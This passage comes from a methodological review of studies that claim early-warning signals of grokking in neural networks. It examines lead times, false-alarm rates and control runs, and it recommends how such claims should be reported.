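The study covered two tasks: SCAN, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, tracking how many brackets are open. Xu defined the start of the signal as the first step at which the defect was above 20 and also more than ten times its initial level, and grokking as 98% test accuracy for three evaluations in a row. The signal preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked (the other had no detectable signal) and in all 15 Dyck runs. At the slowest learning rates, the signal started within the first 5% of the time to grokking.

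The leads were this long because the signal began very early, and its timing often had little relation to when the network grokked. In all three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, the signal began at step 200, but grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the slope of lead on grokking time is exactly 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest signal grokked last, and the run with the latest signal grokked first.

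Xu also fitted a power law to the 11 SCAN runs,

L = 0.149 · G^1.18,

which explains 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the lead. The exponent is above 1 on both tasks, and Xu suggests that this is a universal property of grokking. But a signal that ignores grokking produces the same pattern. If the signal had begun at step 1,000 in all 11 runs, the fit would have an exponent of 1.21 and explain 98.5% of the variance. The exponent exceeds 1 because subtracting a constant removes a larger share of a short time than of a long one.

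The definition of grokking also matters. In a separate analysis with the same task, seeds and learning rate, Xu used the first step with 95% accuracy:

| Dyck seed | Signal begins | 98% accuracy, three times in a row | 95% accuracy, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 2,900 | 600 |
| 137 | 200 | 4,400 | 1,400 |
| 2024 | 200 | 7,500 | 1,000 |

The leads fall from between 2,700 and 7,300 steps to between 400 and 1,200, and a different seed becomes the slowest to grok. In another run, with a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy first reached 98% at step 900, when the signal began, but did not stay there for three evaluations until step 11,900. The lead is therefore 0 or 11,000 steps, depending on whether accuracy has to be sustained. Xu has a good reason to require sustained accuracy, since accuracy swings violently in these runs. But the signal only had to cross its threshold once, and applying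 the stricter rule to accuracy alone lengthens the lead.

As controls, Xu trained six networks without weight decay and reported no false positives because none of them grokked. But a false positive is a control that crosses the defect threshold without grokking, so the relevant count is how many of the six crossed it. There is some reason to expect crossings, because in earlier work on modular arithmetic, which Xu cites, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok. That would satisfy the tenfold part of the rule, though not necessarily the minimum of 20.

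The study does include a comparison with random walks, but it tests how consistently the weights move along one main direction, not whether the defect crosses its threshold unusually early. Xu generated artificial weight trajectories with the same step lengths as the real ones and random directions. The real weights moved along one main direction much more consistently than the random ones did.

Xu also intervened on training. Restricting updates to the main directions of weight movement delayed or prevented grokking on all the tasks, but discarding part of the gradient could slow learning for many reasons. Adding noise to increase the defect made a network trained on SCAN grok after about 8,500 steps. Xu describes this as 32% faster than the fastest ordinary run, but that run took about 9,500 steps, so the improvement is about 11%. This 1,000-step difference is small compared with the spread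 of the ordinary runs, which took from 9,500 to 17,500 steps.

### Detectors that count their false alarms

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* tested an alarm on both grokking and non-grokking runs. The paper recorded the log-probability that a network gave to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples and summarised these values by 19 quantiles. In each window of 500 steps, it fitted a linear model of how the quantiles changed. The residual is the part of that change that the linear model cannot reproduce, and a large residual suggests that the network's behaviour is changing unusually.

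Their main rule raised an alarm when the residual exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. They tried it on 17 runs with new seeds, five of which reached 99% test accuracy late enough to count as grokking. They also tried looser and stricter thresholds:

| Residual needed for an alarm | Grokking runs with an alarm beforehand | Non-grokking runs with an alarm | Median lead |
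|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The rule with a lead of 1,774 steps raised an alarm in nearly every run, so that lead is weak evidence that the rule predicts grokking. The main rule is better but still weak. If ten alarms fell at random among the 17 runs, at least four would land in the five grokking runs 28% of the time. The 95% interval is 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead. That median excludes a grokking run whose alarm came too late, and including it lowers the median lead to 574 steps.

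The threshold did not transfer reliably between seeds. In another 16 runs, the main rule raised no alarms and so missed all five runs that grokked. The researchers report this and don't claim to have calibrated the rule. Their stated aim is to find periods of training that deserve closer inspection, which is more modest than forecasting.

A forecast based on the step number alone would have done well against the main rule. In nine runs with a weight decay of 1, grokking came at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361. A forecast issued at step 2,330 in every such run would give the same typical lead as the main rule, and would come about three standard deviations before the average grokking time. The researcher chooses the weight decay, so this forecast needs no internal metric.

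The researchers compared the residual with weight norm by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking one. The residual's AUROC was 0.93 on the 17 new runs. On a set of 22 runs, scoring each run by its highest value of the metric, the residual's AUROC was 0.41, which is no better than guessing, while weight norm's was 0.98. The runs differed in weight decay, so weight norm may mainly have reflected each run's weight decay setting.

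Weight norm did worse as an alarm. When the researchers chose thresholds that gave a 50% false-alarm rate on one set of runs and applied them to another, the residual flagged three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, while weight norm flagged none. A metric that is good at identifying which runs will grok can therefore still be poor at indicating when.

A run is "non-grokking" in this study if it did not generalise within 6,000 steps. Some networks without weight decay take more than 500,000 steps to generalise, so a few false alarms could come from runs that would eventually grok, although an alarm hundreds of thousands of steps early has little practical value.

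Halving the learning rate when the alarm went off prevented grokking in one of ten runs and did not reliably speed it up in the others.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* compares an entropy measure with the alignment between a network's representation and the waves that solve modular addition. Over 1,313 evaluation points before grokking, their correlation within each of five seeds averaged −0.82. But in a feedforward control network, entropy fell without grokking, and the alignment was only about 0.05 at the end of training. The control run shows that falling entropy is not enough to predict grokking, despite its strong correlation with alignment in the networks that did grok.

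### What a claim of early warning should report

The researcher should fix the signal's threshold, the definition of grokking and the length of training in advance. If the definition requires accuracy to stay high for three evaluations, the signal should have to last about as long. It is also useful to report how far ahead of grokking the signal appears under several thresholds, provided the false-alarm rate is given for each.

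Control runs should use the same weight decay as the grokking runs if possible, and there should be enough of them to put a useful limit on the false-alarm rate. If a metric raises no alarm in six controls, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% (one-sided 95% limit). Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 controls with no alarms.

Control runs used to tune a detector no longer provide independent evidence of how well it works. The spectral lock-in detector mentioned earlier raised false alarms with a short window but not with a long one. A researcher who picks the long window for that reason has to measure the detector's false-alarm rate on new runs.

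The proposed signal should then be compared with simpler ones, such as weight norm and a fixed step number, with all thresholds set to give the same false-alarm rate. For a signal meant to predict when grokking will happen, the most direct comparison is of the errors in the predicted step. In the runs with a weight decay of 1, predicting the average grokking time for every run would give a typical error of about 361 steps, so a useful metric would need a smaller error.

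The report should also list the signal step and grokking step for every run and compare them within each training setting, not across learning rates. About 20 runs in one setting give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between the two steps, if the grokking step varies enough from run to run.
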